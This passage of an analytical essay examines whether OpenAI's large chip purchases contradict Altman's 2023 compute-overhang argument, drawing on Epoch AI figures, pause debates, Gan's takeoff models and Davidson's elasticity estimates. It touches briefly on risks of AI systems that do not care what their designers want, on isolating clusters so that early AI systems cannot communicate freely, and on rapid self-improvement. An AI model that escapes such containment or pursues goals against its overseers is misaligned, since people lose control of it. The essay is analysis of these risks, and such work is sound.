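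The conclusion addresses only one of Altman's two reasons for wanting AGI early. Lovely set aside the other, that coordination would be easier, as far from obvious, but did not argue against it. The sixth step also depends on how many chips a project adds, since a 1% increase in the world's supply removes very little of the scarcity.

Lovely also made an argument that does not depend on overhang. In the February statement, Altman had defended work on more capable models by saying that OpenAI's best safety research came from studying them. That is a much weaker reason to build chip factories than to build models, because cheaper compute, Lovely wrote, "speeds things up without any necessary increase in understanding".

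After the deals of 2025, the essay's author judged that it had aged well, since OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion of compute. The deals confirm that Altman's ambitions were serious, but they test the argument less directly than the original project would have. In 2024, Altman wanted money for new factories, which add to the world's supply of chips. In 2025, OpenAI mostly ordered chips and data centres from existing suppliers, and those orders add to the world's supply only if the suppliers expand instead of making other customers wait.

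### The bottleneck

One reader who debated the essay online thought the chip project made a slow takeoff more likely. On this view, heavy investment before AGI is part of gradual progress and leaves the first AGI with fewer unused opportunities.

Another reader replied with two thought experiments. In the first, the next hundred years of technical and economic progress happen tonight. AGI exists tomorrow and takeoff lasts a day, so bringing AGI forward does not always slow takeoff. In the second, everyone on Earth sleeps for 20 years and then carries on from where they stopped. AGI comes 20 years later but takeoff is exactly as fast, so delay does not always speed it up.

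On this account, the argument depends on which input limits AI progress as systems get close to being dangerous. An advocate of slow takeoff can speed up the other inputs, because people then get to study more advanced systems while the bottleneck keeps the most dangerous ones out of reach. The bottleneck is the input that person should least want to increase. People who expect AGI to come from larger versions of today's models mostly think that chips are the bottleneck, or a large part of it, and Altman's worry about overhang makes little sense unless he thought so too.

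The expansion is also a problem for OpenAI's argument if the missing input is an idea, because whoever has the idea will have a larger stock of chips to use it on. This is the older sense of a compute overhang.

More chips can also shorten takeoff by bringing its end forward more than its start. Suppose takeoff would have begun in five years and lasted five. If extra chips bring its start forward by one year and its end by four, it will begin in four years and last two. People would lose one year of preparation before takeoff and three years of takeoff itself. The trade that Altman proposed in 2023 gave up only time before takeoff.

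A participant who worked on AI chips objected that designers fit these chips to the networks companies run today. An AI of a very different design might run badly on them, which would make the stock of chips less dangerous than its size suggests. This limit is real, but it does little to reduce the concern about OpenAI, which has said it will use its new hardware to train models on the path to superintelligence and so presumably expects the hardware to suit them. Factories that can make one kind of AI chip in enormous numbers can also switch to another.

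### Low supply now, high supply later

Altman's preference for short timelines depends on overhang being lower now than it will be later. In 2023, two outsiders who did not fully accept his conclusion tried to make the strongest case for it. They gave three reasons why the supply of compute might jump in the future. Chip technology might suddenly improve. Governments might ban large training runs, causing unused capacity to build up until the ban ended. Or the money available for compute might suddenly increase.

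By early 2024, Altman was asking investors for a sudden, large influx of capital into chips. In the overhang argument, the prospect of such an influx had been a reason for OpenAI to reach AGI quickly, before it happened.

Increasing the future supply of chips strengthens the case for haste. The more chips a developer helps to order for 2030, the more it has to gain by reaching AGI before then. This reasoning is logically sound, but it makes a poor safety plan because the developer is paying to increase the danger it is racing to stay ahead of.

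If the extra chips come soon enough, reaching AGI earlier no longer reduces the overhang at all. Suppose the world is due to have 3 million suitable chips in 2028 and 10 million in 2032, and a developer can reach AGI in either year.

| How the developer proceeds | Year of AGI | Chips in the world when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 2032 | 10 million |
| Hurries, without affecting supply | 2028 | 3 million |
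| Hurries, and adds a tenth to supply | 2028 | 3.3 million |
| Hurries, and quadruples supply | 2028 | 12 million |

The critics are right about the last row. In the third row, the developer has made the overhang slightly worse than it needed to be, but moving quickly has still reduced it by two thirds. Which row applies to OpenAI depends on how much it has added to the world's chip supply.

### Whether others would have built the capacity anyway

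OpenAI's defenders can reply that the chips would have been made even if OpenAI had not bought them. If so, its purchases did little to change the world's supply and do not undermine its 2023 argument.

Soon after the Journal's report, Alexander wrote in *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* that he thought the same growth would happen without Altman's project, but more slowly and piecemeal, over decades. He preferred that outcome because it left more time to prepare. Overhang depends on how many chips exist on a particular date, so the fact that somebody else would have made a chip in 2040 doesn't justify making it in 2027.

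Ordinary investment then moved faster than Alexander expected. He had estimated that training a model two generations beyond GPT-4 would take about 10 gigawatts of power, without allowing for better algorithms. A little over two years later, OpenAI had contracts for that much capacity in the United States, even though Altman had not raised $7 trillion. This partly supports the reply, because investors were clearly willing to pay for a great deal of hardware, but OpenAI was one of the main customers for it.

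Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, out of the equivalent of 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide. The range for the world total reflects uncertainty about how long new chips take to install. For OpenAI's figure, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

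OpenAI's share is much lower when measured by spending. It expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, while the industry's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. But OpenAI mostly rents its compute, so this compares one year's rent with the full price of new buildings and chips. A fairer comparison uses the cost of the capacity that suppliers are adding for OpenAI. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 a year earlier. At Stargate's original ratio of $50 billion per gigawatt, the additional capacity would cost $155 billion to $205 billion.

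| Measure | OpenAI | World | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in operation, end of 2025 | 1.7 million H100-equivalents | 12 to 16 million | 11 to 14% |
| Spending in 2026, counting OpenAI's yearly bill | $50 billion | Nearly $1 trillion | About 5% |
| Spending in 2026, counting the full cost of OpenAI's new capacity | $155 to $205 billion | Nearly $1 trillion | About 16 to 21% |

The last row is rough because suppliers pay for part of a site before the year it opens. It still suggests that OpenAI accounts for a larger share of new construction than of the compute already running.

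OpenAI looks smaller by ownership than by any of these measures, because it owns very little hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone had about a quarter. Much of this hardware has little to do with OpenAI. Google's own services use a good deal of it, as do the systems that choose posts and advertisements for people on Meta's sites. But Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have promised OpenAI large amounts of capacity. Ownership figures count a data centre as Oracle's even if Oracle built it only because OpenAI agreed to rent it.

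None of these shares measures how much less compute the world would have if OpenAI had bought none. In one respect they exaggerate its effect. Chips were in short supply in 2026, and the price of renting them had risen by about 30 per cent by May, so other customers would buy much of what OpenAI gave up. If it cancelled an order for 100,000 chips and other customers took 70,000 of them, the order would have added only 30,000 to the world's supply.

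An upper limit on this direct effect can be estimated by assuming that the chips OpenAI uses would otherwise never have been made. In that case, the world's stock at the end of 2025 would have been 10 to 15 per cent smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year, and at that pace it would have made up the difference in five to eight weeks. So if OpenAI's purchases brought AGI forward by more than about two months, there would be fewer chips in the world when it arrived than if OpenAI had bought none. Critics who count only OpenAI's own orders therefore have a hard time showing that the company has defeated its own argument.

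However, the calculation assumes that everyone else would have built at the same pace without OpenAI, so the shares understate its effect. The release of ChatGPT set off the boom in AI hardware, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Rivals have since ordered chips partly to keep up. If the world's stock had doubled every year instead of tripling, it would be 8 times as large after three years instead of 27 times, a much bigger difference than any of OpenAI's contracts could make. No one knows how much of that difference OpenAI caused. Epoch AI credits it with starting the boom but does not hold it wholly responsible, and another company might have released a popular chatbot a year or two later. This argument also applies more to the launch of ChatGPT than to Stargate.

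The reply that others would buy any chips OpenAI declined will weaken if OpenAI keeps growing faster than the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's compute and expand it a third faster than everyone else. They would have two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths within five. By then, few other buyers would be left to take the chips they declined, and chipmakers would be planning their factories around these two customers.

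Defending OpenAI on the grounds that its share of compute is small raises another problem. If a company with roughly an eighth of the world's compute is too small to affect the supply of chips, it may also be too small to affect when AGI arrives, because its rivals would get there soon after. Moving faster reduces the overhang only if OpenAI can make AGI arrive much sooner while barely changing the chip supply. That is plausible for research, since one laboratory's discovery can spread to all the others, but less plausible for compute purchases, which affect the date of AGI through the chips themselves.

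### The charge of rationalisation

Critics who see a contradiction disagree about the merits of the overhang argument itself. Lovely took it seriously, thought the chip project was hard to reconcile with it, and asked Altman to say so if he had changed his mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose any attempt to build superintelligence with current methods, reject the argument. In the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, they call it Altman's "excuse" for rushing and say that his rush to build hardware showed it to be hollow. They also think it was a non sequitur from the start. Nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and they argue that building one as early as possible would not change that.

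The suspicion predates the chip project. After Altman shared a draft of the February 2023 statement, one reader told him that its case for releasing weaker systems step by step looked like a rationalisation for doing enjoyable work on more capable AI. In his early reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander raised the possibility that OpenAI might be a normal company that wants to make money and publishes pleasant statements to defuse criticism. He also passed on the writer Brian Chau's more cynical theory that a company which calls its products dangerous is advertising their power. Alexander said that he hated this conclusion and was trying to resist it, and he pointed out that OpenAI had talked about safety since its founding in 2015.

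In 2023, OpenAI's actions could not show whether concern about overhang guided its decisions, because the overhang argument supported what the company already wanted to do. The chip project was the first prominent case in which taking overhang seriously would have required OpenAI to give something up. Altman pursued the project anyway, and OpenAI did not mention overhang when it later announced its large purchases. This is decent evidence that the concern was not guiding the company's decisions.

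The expansion is weaker evidence that Altman was insincere. He may have changed his mind without announcing it. He may have used an argument that seemed to fit without working out what else it implied. He may also believe that faster progress is good for people alive today and worth some added risk, in which case overhang was only a supporting reason. Alexander reported in *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* that people who had trusted OpenAI because of the overhang argument felt betrayed. His own view was milder. He thought the company cared about safety, but "only insofar as that’s compatible with scaling up AI as fast as possible".

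Even if the worst of these explanations is true and Altman never believed the overhang argument, it could still be sound. Its premises are about how quickly chips accumulate and what an AGI could do with them, and neither depends on his reasons for making the argument. If the argument is correct and OpenAI has ignored it, OpenAI was wrong to make the purchases.

Motive does matter to anyone who accepted the argument on trust. Some readers in 2023 may have given weight to OpenAI's endorsement because they thought the company knew more than they did about how its systems would develop. That endorsement is weaker evidence if the company would have endorsed any argument for moving quickly, though this does not affect readers who examined the premises for themselves.

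OpenAI's motive also matters because its strategy depends on people using the extra time from a slower takeoff well, and the leading developers would have to do much of that work. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the companies that hurry now must become model citizens when the stakes rise, and use their lead to work on safety instead of lucrative products. A developer that used the overhang argument as a pretext could be entirely right about the overhang and still be unlikely to slow down when the time came.

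## The case that using compute as soon as it is built keeps the overhang small

OpenAI's defenders can reply that if developers use each new chip as soon as it arrives, they leave little unused potential, or overhang, for an AGI or a reckless rival to exploit all at once, however many chips they buy. This is a better defense than pointing to OpenAI's small share of the world's chips.

### Adding hardware in small steps

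If a developer always trains the best model its chips and methods allow, it trains a somewhat better one each time more chips arrive. The most capable existing model then stays close to the most capable one anyone could build, so no single decision can raise capability very far. Researchers can study each model, and the public can use it, before a stronger one replaces it. Altman recommended this kind of gradual exposure in February 2023, and each step requires new hardware.

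The argument works better for the newer sense of overhang, the room to scale up training, than for the older one, the number of copies of an AI system that existing chips could run. Larger training runs use up the room to scale, but they don't reduce the number of copies those chips could run.

Readers of Lovely's essay defended the chip project along these lines. The one who thought the project favoured a slow takeoff relied on an argument from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system will already be transforming the world when the real one arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his test of a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles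 over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent in recent decades.

Growth like that would require enormous investment beforehand. In a debate about takeoff speeds, Christiano guessed that annual spending might reach trillions of dollars. He estimated that spending at the time was about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research. To the reader, a project on Altman's scale looked like a normal part of the run-up to a gradual takeoff.

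This doesn't show that the project would make takeoff more gradual. Even if every slow takeoff comes with heavy investment, adding investment can speed takeoff up, and it will if chips are the bottleneck. The reader later admitted getting carried away, and named nuclear power, genetic engineering and zoning as inefficiencies that an AGI would exploit well before a shortage of chip factories. But the reader kept a narrower claim that is harder to dismiss, which is that if governments held training runs to one fixed size for a decade or longer, a rogue developer could easily build something far more powerful than anyone else had.

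The participant who worked on AI chips defended the project by imagining that investors ignore AI for 20 years while the cost of compute keeps halving every two or three years. Compute would then be 256 times cheaper, so hardware that would have cost $7 trillion would cost $27 billion. Sooner or later somebody would train a large network on it almost casually, and capability would jump. In the actual boom, each new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, and its owner soon learns what a slightly larger model can do and how it fails.

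This optimism depended on developers isolating their clusters and stopping early AI systems from communicating freely or remembering more than a few hours, so that failures stayed separate. Buying chips does not help meet those conditions. The engineer also agreed that Altman's project would make takeoff faster, but denied that it would make takeoff sudden, and accepted that a gradual takeoff could be as dangerous as a sudden one if it were fast enough.

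### How a pause could create an overhang

If steady use keeps the overhang small, a rule that stops developers from using their chips should enlarge it. Opponents of pausing AI often argue this. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

*AI pause will likely backfire* notes that most pause proposals at the time covered AI software but not hardware research, because chips have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued through a pause, AI systems would run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after 20. Lifting the pause all at once would make the whole improvement available for training. The essay argues that this would be very dangerous, because researchers correct AI systems by watching how they behave, and a sudden jump would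 leave little time to do so.

The jump could be larger if developers also kept adding chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models takeoff with compute growing fourfold a year, about as fast as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power has grown. Suppose the training compute developers can afford grows at that rate while governments freeze the size of training runs for two years. Developers could then afford runs 4 × 4 = 16 times as large as the freeze allowed, and the first run after it ended could be that large.

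Better chips account for only a small part of the 16-fold increase. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it grows about 1.7-fold in two years. The remaining factor of about nine must come from larger budgets, so the size of the overhang depends mostly on whether anyone keeps buying chips during the freeze.

| Conditions over the two years | Largest run at the end | Affordable run at the end | Possible jump |
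|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 16 | 16 | None |
| Runs may double in size each year | 4 | 16 | 4-fold |
| Freeze, while chip purchases continue as before | 1 | 16 | 16-fold |
| Freeze, with flat budgets and better chips | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7-fold |
| Freeze, with no growth in affordable compute | 1 | 1 | None |

The second row resembles the limit on the rate of growth that Altman suggested in 2023. Such a limit creates a smaller overhang than a freeze, but still creates one if developers' stock of chips grows faster than the amount of compute they are allowed to use for training.

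The best-developed reply, *Against argument from overhang risk*, is a forum post written in August 2023 and published later. The author expects a pause to reduce demand for almost everything AI progress requires. Companies would invest less in chip design, factories, research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work has to happen in sequence, so developers could not catch up quickly after the pause. If AGI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause would also delay it directly.

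A commenter under the post expected a far bigger jump. Three new generations of Nvidia chips in three years, each four times as good as the last, would give 64 times as much compute for the same money. An equal gain from better algorithms would raise this to 4,096 times, and if developers also doubled their spending each year, the total would exceed 32,000 times. The author replied that Nvidia plans its products around expected demand, and asked whether developers would keep raising their budgets through a pause that might last ten years. The commenter's hardware figure also looks much too high, because on the trend in *AI pause will likely backfire*, the same money would buy about 2.3 times as much compute after three years.

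Another commenter thought the reply worked for a thorough pause on AI research, but not for the kind governments might realistically adopt, which would cover only the largest training runs. The commenter argued that because existing models were already valuable, companies would keep buying chips and improving algorithms, and about 90 per cent of the overhang problem would remain. This objection became stronger between 2023 and 2026. According to Friar, OpenAI's revenue from customers pays for its next round of hardware, so it would have good reason to keep buying chips while a freeze kept its training runs small. A pause that also covered chip purchases or production would avoid most of the problem.

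Historical evidence is of limited help. The forum discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* includes a check for overhang in the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. Treaties limited warship construction for part of the period between the world wars, and the data seem to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. This suggests that catching up after a limit is possible but far from automatic.

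### Lifting the limit gradually

Governments could also avoid a sudden jump by raising the limit in stages. Suppose that after the two-year freeze they let the largest run grow eightfold a year, while affordable compute keeps growing fourfold. The 16-fold gap left by the freeze would halve every year and close after four years. But developers would still scale up faster during those years than they would have without the freeze. *AI pause will likely backfire* raises this objection to phased endings, and also argues that politicians probably wouldn't manage a careful phase-out.

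If the limit rises only fourfold a year, developers scale up at the usual pace and stay two years behind where they would have been. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* places the outcome for a leading developer that stops for a while somewhere between catching up and merely resuming its old pace.

A slow schedule restrains only the developers that follow it. Anyone who breaks the agreement can still use the full 16-fold headroom. Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem with two rival countries. At the start of a pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because its compute would have kept growing. As the pause continues, the leader has less time to respond and needs closer monitoring to deter cheating. In an example with assumed values for the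 gains and losses, both countries have reason to cooperate only until month 18.9.

### What a faster catch-up does to risk

Capability need not grow in proportion to compute. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so a 16-fold jump in compute makes research four times as fast. Takeoff in the model runs from an AI that can automate software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, which takes 18 months at full speed. Gan's equations also give the length of takeoff after a pause at the start.

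| Pause before takeoff | Length of takeoff afterwards | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 23.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 30.5 months |
| 24 months, with no growth in compute | 18 months | 42 months |

The third row shows the danger that opponents of a pause have in mind. People get an extra year overall but lose nearly a year of takeoff, the period when they would be working with the most informative systems. *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that an overhang would do harm only if developers could use it up within months, and considers this unlikely. In the model they can, provided the pause does not affect compute growth, but the paper disputes that condition.

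Gan nevertheless finds that an early pause can reduce risk even if safety researchers learn nothing during it. The model adds up the danger over the whole of takeoff as a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. Without a pause, H is 1.386 and the probability is 75 per cent, which Gan takes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to H while the world waits with a fairly harmless system. Capabilities then climb faster, which removes 0.201 because the world spends less time with each of the more dangerous systems. H falls to about 1.213 and the probability to about 70 per cent. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the world then waits with a more dangerous system.

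This result depends on the model's assumption that each step up in capability carries the same danger however quickly developers take it. People worried about overhangs reject that assumption. Gan acknowledges that if rushing makes the step itself more dangerous, for instance because nobody has time to test the new system, the faster climb could add more risk than it removes.

### Whether the chips are in use

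The defence of OpenAI's expansion also assumes that developers use new chips promptly. In August 2025, at a dinner with reporters soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5, Altman said the company had better models but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity". He had an interest in stressing the shortage, since he told the same reporters to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). But his claim fits the wider market, where AI chips were scarce.

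If Altman was right, OpenAI had few idle chips, as the defence requires. The defence also requires the public to encounter each new level of capability as it is developed, but by his account OpenAI had already built models that the public could not use. More hardware could let OpenAI offer those models widely, which is a reasonable safety argument for buying chips to serve customers. The argument fails if the company uses the chips to train a still better model that it cannot offer widely either.

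The evidence from 2026 also suggests scarcity. The rise in rental prices for AI chips would be hard to explain if many owners had idle chips to rent out. But prices measure use only indirectly, since a company can reserve chips for its busiest hours or for next year's product. Friar said OpenAI's capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage.

New hardware also arrives in large blocks, which makes it harder to use promptly. The first stage of the Ohio campus, due in 2028, equals about two fifths of all the capacity OpenAI was using in 2025, although it will be a much smaller share of what the company has by then.

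Scarcity also doesn't settle what would happen after a pause. *Against argument from overhang risk* took the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence against a sudden jump. Manufacturers that expanded cautiously during a boom would presumably be even more cautious if their largest customers cut their orders. A commenter blamed the shortage on physical limits to how fast factories can be built, and on Nvidia's lack of competitors. If so, supply could keep growing during a pause as the factories opened and rivals entered the market.

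### Busy chips can change jobs

AI capabilities could still jump even if every chip were in use, because owners can switch busy chips to other work. The older definition of an overhang therefore counts chips that are already in use.

Suppose a developer uses 70 per cent of its chips for customers and 30 per cent for research, with none idle. It discovers a much better training method and, without buying any chips, moves half of the customers' chips to research. Research compute rises from 30 per cent of the total to 65 per cent, or 2.2-fold. At fourfold growth a year, that increase would normally take almost seven months. If the discovery also cuts the hardware needed to run each copy of a model to a tenth, the chips still serving customers can run ten times as many copies.

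ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and a company that took away half the chips serving them would lose revenue and attract attention. That would discourage a developer from reassigning chips for a small gain, but it would do little to discourage one that believed it was about to overtake all its rivals. A method that lets fewer chips serve the same customers would also avoid most of the lost revenue and attention.

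The problem is clearest in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. The two countries would hold back software progress from about 2030 while building a great deal more compute, and they would have plenty of uses for it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* supports building the compute because inspectors can guard chips more easily than algorithms, and because extra compute lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. It also calls the added compute "dry tinder" and warns that if the deal broke down, this compute could leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown.

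Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates the overhang that could build up under Plan A, a hypothetical deal that would hold back AI software while compute grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, or less than a day if it failed in 2040. These figures are guesses, and OpenAI, unlike Plan A, is not deliberately holding software back. But they show how large an overhang can become even while the chips are in constant use.

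Forethought suggests limiting hardware first and raising capability slowly through software, partly because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments can later allow companies to build more compute, but to reduce it they would have to destroy expensive data centres and factories whose owners would fight to keep them.

Chips that are already in use can still be switched to a better algorithm, and the best answer to this problem is Christiano's gradualism. If algorithms improve in small steps, developers gain only a little from each switch. Using hardware continuously keeps the overhang small only if new ideas also arrive continuously. Christiano thinks they probably will, but Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. If a breakthrough comes suddenly, the size of the jump will depend on how many chips its owner can switch over, and it will matter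 little that they were already in use.

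## Whether more hardware makes takeoff faster

Critics of OpenAI's expansion expect extra chips to speed up takeoff, while its defenders expect that if developers buy and use chips early, there will be less room for a jump later. Extra hardware brings capable AI sooner and, separately, changes how fast AI improves after that.

### An earlier start and a faster climb

In 2023 Altman expected an early AGI to come with a slow takeoff, but the arithmetic of growth doesn't link the two. Researchers often measure progress by effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, and takeoff begins when developers have 1,000 times today's effective compute and ends after another 1,000-fold increase.

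| What happens to hardware | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 years |
| Developers get ten times as many chips today, then grow as usual | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 years |
| Faster building lifts growth to about 32-fold a year | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Developers get ten times as many chips today, but growth slows to tenfold every two years once takeoff begins | Year 2 | Year 8 | 6 years |

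A single large purchase makes takeoff happen a year earlier but doesn't change how long it lasts. Critics have in mind the third row, where developers keep building faster during takeoff. Defenders hope for the last row, where early buying uses up money, electricity and factory space that developers would otherwise have used later. OpenAI's plans look a little like the last row, since they imply much slower compute growth from 2025 to 2030 than in the two years before.

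People expect a takeoff mainly because AI systems will do the research that improves them. The table leaves out this research, which will require chips.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to quantify that feedback. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

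His main input is the gap in effective compute between those two systems. Davidson put it between one and nine factors of ten, most likely around four, according to the summary on Astral Codex Ten. Other inputs cover how much investors will spend, how quickly chips and algorithms improve, and how much researchers get in each other's way when more work at once. The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 lesser ones. Davidson ran it many times with values drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible, and looked at the spread of results.

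Better AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs that produce still better AI. It also automates part of the work of designing chips and algorithms, so both improve faster and the next AI can automate more of that work. In Davidson's central scenario, AI goes from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent in about three years, and becomes far better than people at nearly everything within another one to 12 months.

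Astral Codex Ten quotes an example that shows why the end of takeoff goes so quickly. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. Further doublings get harder, so by the time AGI arrives, one might take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But a developer that could train an AGI in four months could run about 100 million copies of it on a tenth of the same hardware. If every copy matched a human researcher and none duplicated another's work, they would finish the next doubling in about two weeks. Davidson rounded this up to about a month.

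The same example shows how reaching AGI early by buying chips could make takeoff faster. If extra hardware made up for weaker algorithms, researchers would have used up fewer of the easy improvements. If a doubling had become only 10 times as hard instead of 100, the same 100 million copies would need a day and a half to achieve it. More hardware thus enlarges the overhang of undiscovered algorithms that Alexander described.

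Davidson's results do show the pattern Altman expected, in which slower takeoff goes with earlier AGI. When Davidson shortened takeoff by two years and kept the difficulty of full automation the same, full automation arrived three years later than it otherwise would have. This is because AI in a slow takeoff becomes useful for research long before it can do everything, and its help makes full automation arrive sooner. Scarce chips were not the cause. Davidson also found that if full automation is easier than people think, AGI comes sooner and takeoff is faster, so whether short timelines go with slow takeoff depends on why they are short.

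One result favours the defenders. In takeoffs of less than a year, much of the speed came from a sudden rise in spending on training, as developers took over a larger fraction of the world's chips. Money that OpenAI and its rivals spend beforehand cannot add to that rise. Davidson had expected investors to recognise AI's importance around 2034, but Alexander already thought in 2023 that this date was much too late.

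The model is now mostly of historical interest. Its central estimate for the arrival of AGI was 2043, and its author has since changed his mind about how badly a shortage of compute would hold back AI researchers, which is one of the model's most important parameters.

### Labour and compute in AI research

AI research needs labour (people or AI systems that have ideas and write code) and compute to run experiments that test the ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens, and a shortage of either holds up the work. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a lack of the other.

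With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on both inputs, research output R is

R = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

where L is research labour and C is compute. Today's level of each is 1, so R is also 1. Now suppose AI systems multiply research labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. R becomes 2 / (0.01 + 1), or 1.98. A hundred times as many researchers have not quite doubled the pace of research, and a million times as many would not take it past 2. If compute also rises to 10, R becomes 2 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 18. The compute alone, with labour still at 1, would have raised R only to 1.8.

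The general form is R = (½L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½C<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity. When the elasticity is 1, R = √(LC).

| Elasticity | L = 100, C = 1 | L = 100, C = 10 | L = 1,000, C = 10 | Highest possible R with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 27.7 | 59.9 | 32 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 31.6 | 100.0 | No limit |
| 2 | 30.3 | 43.3 | 302.5 | No limit |

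If labour and compute substitute easily, as in the bottom row, AI researchers speed up the work 30-fold on the chips they already have. Ten times as much compute for experiments then increases the speed by less than 50%. In the top row, the same increase in compute makes the work nine times faster.

AI researchers also run on chips, so hardware matters more than it appears to in the bottom row of that comparison. A developer with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments and ten times as many AI researchers, which raises L from 100 to 1,000 and C from 1 to 10. Research output then rises tenfold, whatever the elasticity. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast.

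More hardware makes research faster in every row, so the critics are right about the direction of the effect. The elasticity determines how fast takeoff could be without more hardware. If it is low, AI researchers soon have to wait for chips, and ending the shortage gives up much of what makes a world short of chips safer by Altman's standard. If it is high, takeoff could be very fast even with a modest stock of chips. OpenAI's purchases would still speed it up, but Altman's 2023 hope that scarcity would slow takeoff would have had little basis from the start.

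### Estimates of the elasticity

Most estimates come from other industries. Epoch AI cited research that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, and argued that a takeoff driven by software alone would stall early if AI research were similar. In reply, Davidson calculated in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that with an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights, progress on fixed compute could never exceed about six times today's speed. The economic estimates he had heard of ranged more widely, from about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives top speeds between 2 and 100 times today's.

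Davidson thinks these figures are too low for AI research. The economic data cover workplaces where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, and an AI takeoff would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers much smarter. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

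Davidson also works backwards from the top speed. A top speed of two would mean that an unlimited number of the best possible researchers, given all of today's compute, could only double the pace of progress. He finds any top speed below ten implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the hopeless ones early. This argument rests on intuition, and he says that a sceptic could accept the low top speed.

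As algorithms become more efficient, a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips is fixed. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and better algorithms do not increase the number of those. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, as training runs outgrew the supply of chips, and yet algorithms kept improving. This counts against the sceptic's reply, but laboratories were also hiring quickly, and the extra people may have hidden some of the effect of running fewer large experiments.

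Davidson concludes that the elasticity probably lies between 0.83 and 1. An elasticity in that range makes little difference to the early stages of a takeoff, and compute seriously limits progress only when AI labour exceeds the human contribution by a factor of about 100,000. His 2023 model used a value of ρ corresponding to an elasticity of 0.67, which caps progress at four times its current speed. The new estimate moves him only modestly towards the view that a takeoff does not need new hardware. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware.

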